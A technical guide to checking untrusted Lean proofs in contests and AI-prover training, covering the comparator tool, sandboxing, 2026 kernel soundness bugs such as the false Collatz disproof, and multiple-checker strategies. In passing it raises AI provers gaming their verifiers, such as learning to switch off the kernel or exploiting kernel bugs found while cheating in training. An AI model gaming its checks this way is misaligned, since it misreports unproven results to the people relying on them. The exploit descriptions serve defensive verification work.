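| Changes files on the judge's machine during the build | no protection | no protection | no protection | sandbox blocks it |

### Comparator step by step

Henrik Böving wrote comparator for Lean's developers. According to Lean's documentation, it was meant for the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve mathematics problems on the website Kaggle. Böving described the design in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), another discussion among Lean users. Comparator assumes that the challenge file is correct and that the solution file may be "arbitrarily evil".

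When a user couldn't get the tool to run, Böving posted a complete small example in *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025). The organiser's file, `Challenge.lean`, contains one theorem. It says that if P is true and P implies Q, then Q is true:

```
theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q := sorry
```

The contestant's file, `Solution.lean`, repeats the statement and supplies a proof:

```
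theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q :=
  fun _ _ hp hpq => hpq hp
```

The organiser also writes a short configuration file:

```
{
  "theorem_names": ["mp"],
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Classical.choice", "Quot.sound"]
}
```

The first entry lists the theorems the contestant must prove, and the next two name the files that comparator compares. The last is the list of permitted axioms from the previous section. If the challenge has definition holes, the organiser lists them in another entry, `definition_names`.

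Comparator then does the following:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox. Any code in the solution runs at this point, but it can't change the challenge file or the rest of the system.
2. A separate program, also in the sandbox, exports the compiled results as plain text. The export contains the full terms that the kernel checks, with none of the contestant's notation or tactics.
3. Outside the sandbox, comparator reads the two exports and looks for `mp` in each. The two statements must be identical. Every definition that the statement uses must also be identical, as must every definition that those definitions use, and so on. The statement of `mp` uses only the built-in parts of Lean's logic, so there is nothing more to compare.
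4. It collects the axioms that the proof depends on. This proof uses none, so it passes.
5. It sends everything in the solution's export through the kernel. The proof applies `hpq`, a proof that P implies Q, to `hp`, a proof of P. The result is a proof of Q, and the kernel accepts it.

If the challenge were to prove 1 + 0 = 1 and the contestant had redefined addition, step 3 would reject the submission, because the challenge uses Lean's standard addition while the solution uses `instNatAdd`. Contestants can still add any lemmas, definitions and notation that don't change the meaning of the official statement.

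The kernel has built-in knowledge of some basic definitions, such as those of natural-number arithmetic. In 2025 Böving mentioned that a solution might be able to alter one of these definitions without comparator comparing it, if the challenge didn't use that definition. According to Lean's current documentation, comparator always compares definitions that have a special meaning to the kernel.

The comparison is so strict that comparator would reject the proof if the contestant had written the assumptions of `mp` in the opposite order, `(P → Q) → P → Q`, even though the two statements are equivalent. Some more lenient tools accept two statements if Lean can turn one into the other by calculation. This helps when different imports lead Lean to find the same operation by a different route. The team behind the AI prover Seed-Prover used a lenient comparison for its final results and still got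 a few false alarms. Zhu reported in Rute's discussion that adding the line `open Classical` at the top of a file could change the statement enough for the comparison to fail. An organiser can avoid most such disputes by fixing the imports and opening lines of the file and letting contestants run comparator before they submit.

### The malformed number of January 2026

In January 2026, Comparator's export to text made the difference between rejecting and accepting a false proof. SafeVerify and lean4checker skip this step and load the compiled files directly. Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, posted a short file that "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem and whose axiom report listed only the harmless `propext`. A metaprogram in the file put a negative number where Lean's memory should have held a natural number. The kernel does arithmetic on natural numbers with fast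 built-in routines, and these gave contradictory answers when they compared the malformed number with another one. The same contradiction could have proved any other theorem.

lean4checker and SafeVerify both accepted the proof, because loading the compiled file brought the malformed number into memory exactly as the metaprogram had made it. Comparator's exporter instead wrote the number out as text, where it became an ordinary number of about 4.3 billion. When comparator read the text back in, the comparisons gave consistent answers and the kernel rejected the proof.

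Böving called the natural numbers a "red herring". A compiled file contains pointers, memory addresses that a program follows without checking, so an attacker can put almost anything into the checker's memory by getting it to load a hostile file. Lean's kernel relies on every term having been built in the normal way. Comparator guarantees this by reading an export and rebuilding each term from its description. Böving suspected that Rocq's kernel relies on the same assumption and could be attacked in a similar way.

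GasStationManager thought that the kernel should be able to handle such a number, and fixed SafeVerify within six hours. The tool was supposed to reject definitions marked `unsafe`, but it checked for them only after the replay, which had already left them out. It now checks before the replay. This stops Hanson's file, but SafeVerify still loads compiled files, so another kind of malformed object might get through. Böving's argument is more convincing here, since nobody can make a kernel check every address it follows.

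Hanson warned that the trick could in principle have collected bounties on TheoremMarketplace, which used SafeVerify to check proofs. Vadim Fomin, who runs the site, replied that it paid out only play money because he wasn't confident that the checking was robust.

The export removes malformed objects, but it preserves a proof that exploits a bug in the kernel's rules. The Lean Language Reference describes kernel bugs that affected comparator for this reason when the organiser did not also use an independent checker.

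### What comparator takes for granted

A pass from comparator means what it should only under certain conditions. The Lean Language Reference's *Lake*, the manual for Lean's build tool, and the older documentation from Lean give slightly different lists, which together require the following:

- The statements in the challenge file are the intended ones, and everything the file imports is trustworthy.
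- The organiser trusts the project's configuration files and the other packages they bring in.
- Nobody has built the submission, or any other suspicious file, on the judging machine before.
- The sandbox works, and comparator isn't running from an administrator's account.
- The submission doesn't exploit an unknown flaw in the machine's other software or its hardware.
- No single bug makes all the kernels in use accept the same false proof.

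According to Lean's manual, Lean's logic must also be sound and comparator itself must work correctly. At least part of comparator is fairly easy to audit. In 2025 Böving counted 176 lines of code for its checking logic, excluding the protective measures around it.

The condition about earlier builds is the easiest to break by accident. Boris Alexeev hesitated to use comparator because he compiles parts of a solution many times before it is finished. One of those builds, running without a sandbox, could change the challenge file so that comparator later checks for an easier theorem. An author checking their own honest work has little reason to worry about this. For a contest, Rute suggests keeping the challenge file somewhere safe, such as an online repository, and combining it with the solution on a fresh machine.

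Another participant in the discussion, Chris Henson, suggested that deleting the `.lake` directory, where Lean keeps build results, might be enough. The current manual has a similar instruction to start clean, with no such directory. But if a hostile file has already run without a sandbox, it may have altered the challenge file or Lean itself, and deleting `.lake` wouldn't undo that. The organiser should start each judgment from a fresh virtual machine, which also prevents one contestant's submission from interfering with the next.

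The organiser should also write the project's configuration files instead of accepting the contestant's. A Lean project's configuration file can be written in Lean, which makes the file a program. The current version of comparator runs it in the sandbox, but comparator's guarantees still depend on the file being trustworthy.

### What the extra protection costs

In October 2025, comparator took 20 seconds to check a newly announced Erdős proof on one core of a fast desktop processor. It used a prebuilt copy of Mathlib but rechecked the proofs in it with the kernel. At that speed, a contest could easily check a thousand entries, which would take about five and a half hours on one core, or about 20 minutes if 16 cores each checked different entries.

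The same delay is a serious problem for training an AI prover. Checking a million proofs at 20 seconds each would take one core 231 days. Only proofs that compile need the full check, so the actual time would be lower, but Böving guessed that training needs an answer within about a second. Jannis Limperg, who works on such training, explained that expensive graphics processors sit idle while the checker runs, and he wanted an option to trust Mathlib.

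Böving knew how to make a faster version of Comparator, which could treat theorems from a trusted library as axioms and skip their proofs. But Böving didn't want to build this into the official tool, because people would then have to ask what "passed comparator" meant each time they heard it. Voss suggested giving any fast version a different name. Limperg thought clear documentation and a secure default would be enough. For contests, Böving and Voss are probably right, since the public will see the tool's name but seldom the options used.

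Axiom Math's `verify_proof` also compares a submission with an official statement and checks the axioms, but it relies on the running copy of Lean to behave correctly. By default it replaces the contestant's import lines with its own, which lets it reuse a copy of Mathlib that is already loaded. In the documentation's example, checking a one-line theorem takes 160 milliseconds. That isn't comparable with 20 seconds for a research proof, but it shows that the method has little overhead.

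Axiom Math acknowledges that a creative attacker can use metaprogramming to make an invalid proof pass, and it doesn't expect to fix this. It refers people with untrusted code to slower tools that isolate the submission. For a time, it also offered Lean's comparator as its own service, described as slower and more thorough, but the service supported only one older version of Lean.

A fast check is good enough for quick feedback and for practice rounds, where a false pass does no harm, but organisers shouldn't use it to award prizes. An organiser with many entries can run `verify_proof` first and send only the apparent successes to comparator, which saves most of the checking time without making the final decision less reliable. Rute warned that a prover trained with a weak check might learn to get rejected proofs accepted by switching off the kernel.

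Setting up comparator used to be a bigger obstacle than its running time. The first version ran only on Linux and needed a sandboxing program called landrun and a separate exporter that exactly matched the project's version of Lean. Hanson spent much of 2 January 2026, two days before he found the malformed number, getting the small example above to run. He got the same error after putting all the parts on the same version, and succeeded only by going back to an older version. A few days earlier, Rute had asked whether anyone used comparator and guessed that nobody did. Alexeev checked his proofs by hand or with a script that he called "definitely easily exploitable".

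### The current `lake comparator` command

Comparator is now part of Lake, Lean's build tool, and an organiser can run it with `lake comparator --paranoid`. The exporter comes with Lean, so their versions always match. The `--paranoid` option adds several more checkers, also distributed with Lean, and a solution has to pass all of them. The organiser still needs Linux and a sandboxing program, which is now bubblewrap instead of landrun.

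The new sandbox is also stricter. The old one worried Böving because it let a submission read every file on the machine and write to `/dev`, the part of a Linux system that gives programs access to devices. According to the Lean Language Reference, the new one hides users' home directories and lets a submission write only to the project's `.lake` directory. The network is on while Lake fetches the project's dependencies and off during the build, the export and any external checks. The option `--inadvisably-no-sandbox` makes the command work on other systems, but the submission's code then runs with all the user's permissions and the verdict is no longer trustworthy.

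The command returns 0 if it accepts a solution, 1 if it rejects it and 2 if it couldn't judge it. The scoring script should distinguish all three. If it treated 2 as a rejection, a contestant could lose because the organiser had forgotten to install bubblewrap. The `--json` option produces a report with the result of each step and the configuration used, which is worth keeping in case somebody disputes the verdict.

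A related command, `lake check`, needs no challenge file. It builds a project in the same sandbox, replays it through the kernel and fails if it uses any non-standard axiom. This is a safer replacement for lean4checker, but it would accept the proof of 1 + 0 = 0 because it has no official statement to compare the submission with.

The organiser can also have the contestant's file built elsewhere, for instance on a virtual machine, and give comparator only the resulting export, so the judging machine never runs the contestant's code. For a very large proof, another party with more computing power can produce the export. The organiser doesn't have to trust that party, because comparator still compares the statement and sends the proof through the kernel. The challenge's export must come from the organiser. Comparator doesn't check that a submitted export came from the Lean files supplied with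 it, so an organiser who wants to publish the winning source code has to build that code separately and check that it produces an accepted proof.

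## Choosing proof checkers when any checker may have a bug

Comparator's last step checks the contestant's proof with a kernel. If a bug makes the kernel accept a false proof, the earlier exporting and comparing steps won't catch the error. In July and August 2026, Lean's developers fixed several such bugs, most of which people had found with the help of AI.

### A flaw in the logic or a bug in the program

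Lean's logic is a set of rules, and the kernel is a program that should enforce them. A false proof can get through because the rules are bad or because the program doesn't follow them.

For example, Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. One proof that some whole number is greater than 3 might use 4 and another might use 5, and Lean counts them as the same. Lean's rules forbid extracting the number from such a proof, because it would then follow that 4 = 5. If the rules allowed it, the logic would be inconsistent, every checker that implemented the rules correctly would accept 4 = 5, and running a second checker wouldn't help. But if one program fails to enforce the rules, a checker written by somebody else will probably catch the error.

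Carneiro's consistency proof of 2019 is about the rules. It gives no assurance about the C++ code of the official kernel.

The two kinds of fault are a little hard to tell apart in Lean, because nobody has written down a complete set of rules that matches the kernel exactly. Two formal-methods specialists who sign as Max and Thomas complain in their post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* that the type theory is in effect "whatever the kernel accepts". Two checkers can therefore disagree about an odd case without either being clearly wrong. But the contradictions of summer 2026 came from missing checks and other programming errors rather than odd cases, and none of them undermined the logic.

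### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of Isabelle, first reported the disproof as sensational news, then said the proof was wrong.

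Kumar was making a point with the stunt, which Max and Thomas's post describes as a cheeky part of his company's launch. The company uses Candle, a proof checker he co-wrote that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Both Claude and the people who reviewed the file could tell that it contained a cheat.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier found the bugs in lean-zip, reduced the file to a small proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. This account comes from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

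The bug was in the kernel's treatment of inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. The natural numbers, built from 0 and successors, are one such type. A definition can also use a second type along the way, as in this harmless example:

```
structure Labelled (α : Type) (label : Nat) where
  item : α

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Labelled Tree 5 → Tree
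```

A `Labelled` value stores one item, and its type includes a number as a label. A `Tree` is either a leaf or a node that stores another tree with the label 5. `Tree` is a nested inductive type because its own definition uses `Tree` inside `Labelled`.

To check the definition, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type to replace `Labelled Tree 5`. The auxiliary type mentions trees because the stored data is a tree. It omits the label because nothing stored in a `Labelled` value depends on it. Lean's developers call such an argument a phantom parameter. The kernel checked only the auxiliary type, so it never checked the label.

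This doesn't matter when the label is 5. But a metaprogram can send a definition straight to the kernel with a label that breaks Lean's typing rules, and the kernel would accept the whole definition. The ill-typed part could then lead to a proof of False. Ordinary source code can't do this, because the elaborator checks the label before it reaches the kernel. De Moura called the fault an implementation bug, "not a hole in Lean's meta-theory".

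Comparator's default check did not stop this bug. The false proof worked without changing the official statement or adding an axiom. The bad label was ordinary Lean syntax, so it survived the export to text, whereas January's malformed number had turned into a normal one. Comparator then passed the proof to the official kernel, which lacked the check needed to reject it. Lean (2026) confirmed in the notes for version 4.32.2 that the bug "can be exploited even when using comparator".

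nanoda does check phantom parameters, but a version that was a week old had an unrelated bug. Lean has expressions called projections, which take one field out of a structure, such as the first half of a pair. A projection names the type of structure it expects. The old nanoda didn't verify that name, so it could accept a projection that treated a value as if it belonged to some other type. Kumar's file contained a faulty projection of this kind, in exactly the place where Lean's own kernel didn't look. Lean would have caught the bad projection elsewhere, and nanoda would have caught most other bad terms there.

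Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the report about Lean, so an up-to-date nanoda rejected the file. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner's explanation is that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents it as the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official kernel. It is written in Lean rather than C++, but its code for inductive types is a port of the official code and lacked the same check. If an organiser had used the official kernel, lean4lean and a week-old version of nanoda, all three would probably have accepted the disproof.

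### Which kernel bugs reach a contest

Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean 4.32.1 repaired another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A declaration's value must not contain free variables, meaning variables that nothing in the term introduces. The kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, whose values it never unfolds.

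The two bugs posed very different risks to a contest, although both announcements warned that a malicious metaprogram could prove False. The earlier bug required the metaprogram to run in the same process as the kernel, and the Lean project pointed out that such a program already has more direct ways to get a false proof accepted. Comparator runs the contestant's code and the final check in separate processes, so this bug did not affect its users.

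The notes for version 4.33.0 from Lean (2026) list twelve kernel changes from that summer and state for six of them whether comparator users were at risk. Two of the changes fixed soundness bugs that affected comparator. One was the Collatz bug, and the other concerned how the kernel recognises propositions. The rest were precautions or fixed faults that didn't affect comparator. An organiser who hears of a new kernel bug should check whether it affects comparator before deciding whether to stop the judging.

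A general severity score is less useful to a contest organiser. CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) rates the Collatz bug at 6.3 and notes that an attacker has to get a metaprogram to run, for instance by having the victim build a project. Contest organisers routinely build strangers' projects, so this requirement would not stop an attacker in a contest.

Later in August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove False, which he found using the company's internal models. The notes for Lean 4.33.1 describe the fixes (Lean, 2026).

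One of the bugs let a proof reveal its data, as in the 4 = 5 example. Before the kernel extracts a field from a value, it has to determine whether the value is a proof. If it couldn't simplify the type enough to tell, it assumed the value wasn't a proof and extracted the field instead of rejecting the term. nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof.

Another bug was in the kernel's record of earlier comparisons. The kernel often has to calculate whether two terms are equal. Its test never wrongly reports that two terms are equal, but it can miss an equality. It might confirm that a = b and b = c, yet fail to confirm that a = c. To save time, the kernel grouped terms that it had found equal, so after the first two comparisons it would report that a = c. Its results therefore depended on the order of the comparisons. A crafted definition exploited this to make the kernel generate an induction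 rule whose type didn't match the way it computed. Lean's developers replaced the groups with a plain list of past comparisons and their results.

The last bug was in the Lean runtime that supports the kernel. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits and could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use the overflow to corrupt the kernel's memory and obtain a proof of False.

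The table shows how the other two kernels handled these bugs.

| Bug in the official kernel or its runtime | Fixed in | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameter (Collatz) | 4.32.2 | No such bug, but an old version accepted Kumar's file | Same bug |
| Data taken out of a proof | 4.33.1 | Same bug | Probably not affected |
| Comparisons that depended on earlier ones | 4.33.1 | Caught both known exploits | Not reported |
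| Overflowing reference counter | 4.33.1 | Not affected | Possibly exposed, since it runs on Lean's runtime |

nanoda would have missed one of the four bugs and lean4lean at least one other. Current versions of both would probably have stopped every attack that used just one of these bugs.

Lean's developers also added checks that would limit the damage from bugs nobody has found yet. When the kernel accepts an inductive type, it generates the type's induction rule and the way that rule computes. It used to install both without checking them, on the assumption that its own code had built them correctly, but it now checks them. According to the notes for version 4.34.0 from Lean (2026), the kernel also limits the whole numbers it computes to 128 MB. Lean now requires a newer version of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean's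 results wrong in rare cases.

### Searching for bugs with AI

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of False in several checkers. The search found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

The model had more expert hints for some systems than for others, so the counts partly measure how much help it got. They therefore don't reliably rank the checkers, with Lean's kernel at the top and Rocq at the bottom. A fair comparison would need the same hints, computing budget and amount of human effort for each checker.

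The zero for Lean's kernel was also weak evidence that it had no bugs, because the search missed the Collatz bug. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* records how different checkers handle that bug, and Lean 4.28.0, which came out before March's release, accepts the false proof. The bug was therefore already there in March. Somebody working with AI assistance found it four months later.

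The bugs found since then suggest that organisers should expect more. In the month from 22 July, Lean's developers released fixes for at least five ways to prove False, so a checker that is current when a contest opens may be out of date when it closes.

In the post with Thomas, Max thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its bugs by looking for them or whether some turned up because a model was cheating in training. Nobody has published evidence that any turned up through cheating. But a model that finds a kernel bug in training could exploit it in a contest, and the people who entered the model might not know.

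### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each have a 10% chance of containing a bug that an attacker can find and use. If these chances are independent, the probability that both have such a bug is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, which is a tenth of the risk with one checker.

Real checkers are seldom independent. Suppose two checkers each have a 10% chance of a bug, and the code they share has a 5% chance. Each checker's own code must then have about a 5.3% chance of a bug. Both checkers can be fooled if the shared code has a bug (5%), or if it doesn't but each checker's own code does (0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053, or about 0.3%). The total is about 5.3%, so adding the second checker only roughly halves the risk.

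Checkers can share a weakness without sharing any code. Their programmers may have misread the same passage of a guide, or one checker may be a translation of another, as with lean4lean's inductive types. They may also run on the same runtime or use the same arithmetic library.

With independent checkers, the risk also differs between accidents and attacks. A false proof that arises by accident must trigger a bug in both checkers at once, which is much less likely than 1%. An attacker who knows a bug in each checker can exploit both in one file, as in Kumar's proof. For that attacker, 1% is a fair estimate only if 10% was a fair estimate for each checker. If AI searches raise the 10% to 50%, two independent checkers still leave a 25% risk.

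If every checker has to accept a proof, adding another checker, even a poor one, can't make a false proof more likely to pass. But the added checker can reject a valid proof or fail to finish, and then somebody has to find out why. That can take days if the proof is large and the checker's author is a volunteer.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

Lean Kernel Arena is a public test of checkers for Lean. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, written in languages from C++ and Rust to COBOL and TeX. Each entry gets 97 invalid proofs that it should reject and 150 valid ones that it should accept. Another 30 corner cases have no agreed answer and don't count towards the score.

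Many of the tests are small and cover one rule each. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, for example, defines the natural numbers with a wrong induction rule. A correct checker derives the right rule itself and compares it with the one in the file. A buggy checker might compare the file's rule with itself, find a match, and go on to accept a proof of False. None of the 36 checkers accepted this file in November. Other tests come from real attacks, including the Collatz one, and a few are very large, such as all of Mathlib at 5.9 GB.

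A checker may decline a test that uses a feature it doesn't support. Crashes and timeouts also count as declining, which is not an error. The ranking sorts checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject. The table shows some of the results. The times come from instruction counts, so they don't depend on the machine's speed.

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Tests declined | Time for Mathlib |
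|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| official, version 4.35.0 | C++ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 min |
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 min |
| ind-models | Lean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36.0 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16.0 min |
| con-ron | Rust | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9.6 min |
| con-leche | Lean | 0 | 0 | 9 | 17.0 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | 0 | 7 | 0 | 40.3 min |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 2 | 1 | 44 | not completed |
| rpylean | Python | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 min |

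Eleven of the 36 entries gave the right answer on all 247 scored tests. Nine others accepted at least one invalid proof, and one of them, metalean-fast, still accepted the Collatz test four months after the bug became public. Speed is a poor guide to reliability. nano-lean and rpylean both check Mathlib in under two minutes, but one made no errors and the other accepted four false proofs.

lean4lean rejected no fewer invalid proofs than the official kernel, but it also rejected seven valid ones. One of these is a 1.5 GB file called navier-stokes-euler, which is just the sort of large research proof that somebody might enter in a contest. A judge that required lean4lean's approval would have refused it.

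A perfect score shows that a checker handles the faults people have already found and turned into tests. The official kernel would presumably have done very well on an equally large set of tests in June 2026, before anybody knew about that summer's bugs. The tests are also public, so a programmer can fix each failure without improving the rest of the checker. The Arena asks contributors for more invalid proofs, which would make the tests harder to pass this way.

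The list contains fewer distinct checkers than entries. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a fork of nanoda that skips some comparisons to save time. Several other entries are versions of one program for different platforms, such as kefir and kefir-wasm.

AI agents now write whole kernels as well. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* reports that Claude Code did all the work on that checker, in a new programming language designed for AI agents. Its documentation calls it "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the checker accepted two invalid proofs. AI will make new checkers much easier to produce. It is less certain that they will be independent, since the same model might make the same mistake in each.

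### Kernels with correctness proofs

One can prove that a checker accepts a proof only if the rules of the logic allow it. Such a theorem covers every possible input, which tests can't do. The rules must first be written down precisely, and for Lean that is a large part of the job.

lean4lean is the oldest attempt for Lean 4. Because its code is in Lean, Carneiro can state theorems about it and prove them in the same system, and has proved parts of the kernel correct. The work isn't finished. According to Max and Thomas's post, nested inductive types are among the last parts that still need a formal treatment, and this is where the Collatz bug was. People often call lean4lean a verified kernel, but it had the bug in code that nobody had verified.

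con-leche and con-ron are newer verified kernels. In the Arena they gave no wrong answers, but each declined three invalid and six valid tests. The valid ones include an 863 MB file called cedar and two small tests of local definitions. Among the invalid ones are two that try to derive False from definitions marked `unsafe` or `partial`. An organiser who uses either kernel therefore needs a plan for entries that it declines.

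The Arena's valid tests also include a 669 MB file called con-leche, presumably the formal development of that kernel. The official kernel, nanoda and con-leche itself all accept it. This rules out many mistakes in the proofs, but how much an organiser can rely on the proofs depends on what the theorems claim. They may cover the whole checker or leave out the part that reads the exported file. They may be about the program that runs or about a simplified model of it, which matters particularly for con-ron, since its code is in Rust. They may also show only that the checker follows certain rules, not that those rules are free of contradictions.

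Even a proof that a checker is correct rests on assumptions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean can't prove its own consistency, so a proof that Lean's rules are sound has to assume something stronger. The compiler and the hardware also have to work correctly. If the correctness proof is itself written in Lean, a bug in Lean's kernel could in principle let a false proof through, which is a good reason to check the correctness proof with several kernels. Still, a finished proof would rule out the kind of missing check that caused the Collatz bug, which testing can't guarantee.

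### Many kernels or a smaller logic

De Moura recommends more kernels in response to the Collatz case. He argues in his postmortem that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs, and only an outdated version of nanoda accepted it. After the case, Lean's developers promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers.

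The strongest objection to relying on several kernels is that they can share a bug. The official kernel and nanoda were written by different teams in different languages, yet both had the bug that let data out of a proof, so an attacker didn't need to combine separate bugs to fool them. Lean4lean probably didn't have this bug, so adding it as a third kernel would have helped. But the defence then depends on having the right three kernels, and nobody knows in advance which ones those are.

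Paulson asks in the title of his post why so much is in the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in support for inductive types, including nested ones, and for calculating with recursive functions. HOL Light, a proof assistant with a simpler logic, has a kernel of about 500 lines with no built-in inductive types. Instead, ordinary code outside the kernel constructs each new type from simpler ones and proves that it has the expected properties. If that code contains a mistake, the proof fails and the kernel accepts no false theorem. Such a kernel has no code for nested types, so its developers could not have forgotten a check there.

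Small kernels have had bugs too. Paulson says that soundness bugs have turned up in Isabelle and that another could appear tomorrow. In a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz, a developer who signs as Mark wrote that most or perhaps all HOL-family systems had at some point got basic operations such as substitution wrong. These systems also rely on their programming language to stop anyone from creating a theorem without the kernel. Carneiro (2018), in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, mentions exploits of HOL Light through the language OCaml. The popular response, according to Carneiro, is that users should take care not to exploit known bugs, but a contest organiser can't expect that of contestants.

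A small logic also has practical drawbacks. Some Lean proofs depend on calculations inside the kernel and would be much slower to check in a system that justified each step separately. More importantly, contestants want Mathlib, which is a Lean library. An organiser starting a contest on a new topic can choose HOL Light or Candle, but one whose problems use Mathlib's definitions would first have to translate them, and each translation could introduce a misformalisation.

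Breitner's lean-inductive-models is a compromise that would let contestants keep using Lean while a simpler logic checks the difficult part. It takes steps towards translating Lean's inductive types into simpler ones and checking the result. It caught both exploits of the bug in the kernel's memory of comparisons. The Arena appears to list it as ind-models, which got every test right and took only 7% longer on Mathlib than the official kernel. For a contest in Lean, it is probably a better third checker than another conventional kernel, because it is less likely to share bugs with the first two.

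### Running several checkers in a contest

A sensible choice for a Lean contest with prizes is to use the official kernel through comparator, a current version of nanoda, and either ind-models or one of the verified kernels. A proof should pass only if every checker that gives a verdict accepts it. If a checker rejects the proof or declines to give a verdict, a person should find out why before anyone tells the contestant that the proof is wrong.

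The organiser should keep the exported text of each promising entry and recheck it with the newest version of every checker just before paying a prize. Anyone can do this safely because the text contains no code that can run. An old version of nanoda accepted the Collatz proof, but an organiser who had waited and updated the checker would have caught it.

Tools other than kernels can also check the exported text. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms professionally, suggests turning each exported definition back into source code and having Lean elaborate it again. For the Collatz proof, this gives an error because the elaborator checks the label that the kernel ignored. Some valid definitions might also fail this test, so a failure should lead to a closer look rather than a rejection.

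Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether such methods will be enough. Max wins if, within a year of their post, an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result passes comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, but nobody discovers for at least 48 hours that it is flawed. Thomas expects more soundness bugs and more cheating by AI systems, but thinks that some other tool will flag a trick that gets past the kernels as strange. Max thinks that a clever enough bug could be almost impossible to see. Thomas's argument is persuasive for a short file like Gopinathan's, but much less so for one with millions of lines, which Thomas also considers a completely different case.

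Their bet also pays out if the proof is correct but the theorem statement is subtly wrong. In honest work, wrong statements have long been a greater danger than checker bugs. Paulson said in Schmalz's discussion that he had "never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs" in a theorem prover, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. Checker bugs matter more in a contest with prize money, because people and AI systems will search for bugs that honest users never meet. Even so, an organiser with one week left before the launch should probably spend most of it checking the statements, since a third or fourth kernel won't catch a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

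## Relying on SAT and SMT solvers that can give wrong answers

Dafny and Verus accept a program when an SMT solver, usually Z3 or cvc5, finds that no counterexample exists. They have no small kernel that checks a finished proof. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counts 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, far too many for a contest organiser to audit.

### Why "unsatisfiable" is the riskier answer

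Take a formula with two true-or-false variables, x and y, and three clauses that must all hold:

1. x or y
2. not x, or y
3. not x, or not y

A SAT solver should return "satisfiable" with the solution x = false, y = true. Anyone can check that clauses 1 and 2 hold because y is true, and that clause 3 holds because x is false. A wrong solution would fail this check no matter how many bugs the solver has.

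Now shorten clause 3 to "not y". The formula has become unsatisfiable, so the solver has no solution to print. An organiser could still try all four combinations of x and y, but with 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The organiser then has to trust the solver or demand a proof certificate. In LRAT, a common certificate format, one line is enough here:

```
4 0 3 1 2 0
```

The line adds clause 4. Nothing appears between the 4 and the first 0, so the clause is empty and no assignment can satisfy it. The hints 3, 1 and 2 list the clauses to use, in order. Clause 3 makes y false, clause 1 then makes x true, and clause 2 fails. A real certificate can run to gigabytes, but the checker only follows the hints and never has to search.

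*Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) shows how well testing "satisfiable" answers works. It recorded 6,661 runs in which a solver with unusual settings printed a wrong solution. The scripts tested the solutions and rejected the settings for any group of problems in which a solution failed. Without certificates, wrong "unsatisfiable" answers could have gone unnoticed.

According to cvc5's *Options*, this SMT solver does not test its solutions, produce proofs or check those proofs unless the user turns on each feature. Some SMT solutions are also harder to test, for instance when the formula makes a claim about every whole number.

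In program verification, a solver that wrongly answers "unsatisfiable" lets an incorrect program pass, and the program's author has no reason to complain. A wrong "satisfiable" is more likely to be reported because it makes a correct program fail.

### From a program to a solver query

Suppose a function returns the larger of two whole numbers x and y. Its postcondition is that the result r is at least x and at least y. A verifier could turn this into the following query in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers:

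```
(declare-const x Int)
(declare-const y Int)
(declare-const r Int)
(assert (= r (ite (> x y) x y)))
(assert (not (and (>= r x) (>= r y))))
(check-sat)
```

The first `assert` describes the program, which sets r to x if x > y and to y otherwise. The second negates the postcondition, so a solution would be a pair of inputs for which the function returns a wrong result. "Unsatisfiable" means no such inputs exist, so the program is correct.

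A loop needs separate queries for its start, a single iteration and its end. Shah and colleagues give the example of a Verus function that finds an upper bound for the numbers in a list. The query for a single iteration is around 6,000 lines long because Verus adds its axioms for lists and other standard structures.

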